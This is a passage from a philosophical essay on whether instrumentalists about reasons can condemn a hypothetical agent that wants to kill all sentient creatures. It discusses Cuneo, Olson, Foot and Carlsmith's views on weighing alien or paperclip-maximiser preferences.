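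Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), defends morality by comparing moral requirements with requirements to follow the evidence. Many philosophers reject moral requirements because they would bind people regardless of what they want. Requirements to follow the evidence bind people in the same way, so anyone who accepts them can't reject moral requirements on this ground alone. Cuneo also argues that moral and epistemic facts either both exist or both don't. He thinks it hopeless to deny both, because someone who says that there are no reasons to believe anything can't offer a reason to believe her.

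Jonas Olson replies in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) that she can still offer evidence. An argument can show that a conclusion is true, or likely to be true, even if there is no further fact that we *ought* to believe it. This seems a good answer to the charge that her position is self-defeating. But an instrumentalist who adopts it can no longer say that the destroyer ought to believe in the third moon, only that the photographs make it likely that there is one.

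She might instead say that the standard for beliefs comes from what believing is. To believe something is to take it to be true, so someone who ignores the evidence is believing badly. If Hume was right that desires don't represent anything, they can't go wrong in this way, which is a real difference between beliefs and desires. But this reply relies on the constitutivist's idea that an activity can set standards for those who engage in it, so she will have to deal with Enoch's question about why anyone should care to engage in it properly.

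Other instrumentalists appeal to the group's goals instead of the individual's. On their view, we ought to follow the evidence because our communities want accurate beliefs, which would explain why the film-goer can't opt out. But if a community's aims can bind a member who doesn't share them, its aim of keeping people alive could bind him too. If they bind only members, it is hard to see how they bind the destroyer.

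Even if Cuneo's comparison holds, it only removes an objection to moral requirements, without showing that any exist. Someone who has seen one black swan can't dismiss a report of another because of its colour, but the report could still be false. The requirement to follow the evidence also doesn't cover how to treat sentient creatures. To condemn the destroyer, a critic would still have to show that a moral requirement forbids killing them.

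An instrumentalist can therefore be consistent by keeping only the standard about means and treating evidence as a tool. Keeping a separate standard about evidence is harder, because she has to explain why there are only these two. If a standard counts only when it serves the agent's own ends, the agent can ignore evidence that doesn't serve them, such as the photographs of the moons. If a standard can count without serving those ends, she needs another reason to exclude "don't kill everyone".

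### Why everyone else should resist

Nearly everyone else has reason to stop the destroyer, whatever it has reason to do itself. It wants to kill all other sentient creatures, which threatens the projects of almost any creature that must stay alive to pursue them. Parents and misers would want to resist it, and so would sadists, who need living victims. The exceptions are creatures whose ends its success would serve, such as Smart's benevolent world-exploder, who wants to end suffering and might help it.

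A reason to resist may still be too weak to act on. Suppose a hundred people live in a village, and standing guard carries a 1% risk of death. Each extra guard raises the chance that the whole village survives an attack by 0.2 percentage points. A villager who cares only about her own life should stay at home, because the 1% risk outweighs the 0.2-point gain in her chance of surviving the attack. If she cares equally about everyone, she should stand guard, because joining saves 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 lives on average and loses 0.01. A village of purely selfish people who all reasoned well might therefore have no guards.

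The defence of the village then depends on what its people happen to care about, which may seem unreliable. Foot answered a similar worry about her view of morality by recalling the siege of Leningrad. As Hauptli quotes her, the people of the city "were not struck by the thought" that only their fellow citizens' loyalty, which might have been lacking, stood between them and the Germans. Her example shows that a commitment can be strong even if reason doesn't require it, but this would not help a village where few people share the commitment.

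### What the destroyer's wishes are worth

Suppose the villagers have the upper hand and are considering whether to give any weight to what the destroyer wants when deciding how to treat it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this kind of question in an essay about artificial agents whose values differ from ours. The standard example is a machine that wants only paperclips. Carlsmith thinks being nice to others involves giving their preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, even if you think they are wasting their planet.

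Giving weight to preferences can go too far. A pure preference utilitarian wants to satisfy everyone's preferences as fully as possible and counts nothing else. Suppose ten victims each want to live with a strength of 10, for a total of 100. If the destroyer wants them dead with a strength of 101, this theory favours the destroyer. A large enough crowd of mild sadists could likewise outweigh a single victim. Carlsmith rejects the theory, partly because of sadists and paperclip maximisers.

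Carlsmith still gives strange preferences some weight. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. He thinks a liberal society should treat them as it treats stamp collectors. If they came to own most of the universe by fair dealing and turned it into paperclips, he would regard this as a catastrophic waste. But he would still distinguish it from killing people and taking what they have, which justifies much more violent resistance.

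Carlsmith calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do within their own sphere, such as their bodies, homes and property. The sect's wish to make paperclips concerns its own backyards, while the destroyer's wish is entirely about whether others go on living. A sadist who wants to torture people in his own backyard can't appeal to his property rights, because his victims have boundaries too.

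One can test whether the destroyer's wish has a little weight or none. Imagine a couple who are exactly undecided about having a child. The destroyer would prefer that they didn't, since a child would be one more creature to kill. If that wish had any weight, it should settle the matter, which seems absurd. But the couple might equally ignore a kind neighbour who wanted them to remain childless for the sake of peace and quiet. So the result may seem absurd because the destroyer is meddling in the couple's decision, rather than because it wants to kill.

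Refusing to satisfy the destroyer doesn't justify treating it however one likes. Carlsmith allows killing in self-defence where it is necessary and proportionate. Once the villagers have disarmed the destroyer and locked it up securely, killing it is no longer necessary. Its preferences are hard to use as a reason for restraint, since it wants to live only so that it can kill. If it can suffer, the villagers may have a reason not to hurt it, and Carlsmith is open to treating some agents with respect even if they aren't sentient.

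He admits that none of this is neutral, because deciding which differences to tolerate and which to fight depends on particular human values. People who hold those values may need force to defend them. The sadist who helped to guard the village, for example, would probably want to treat the prisoner differently.
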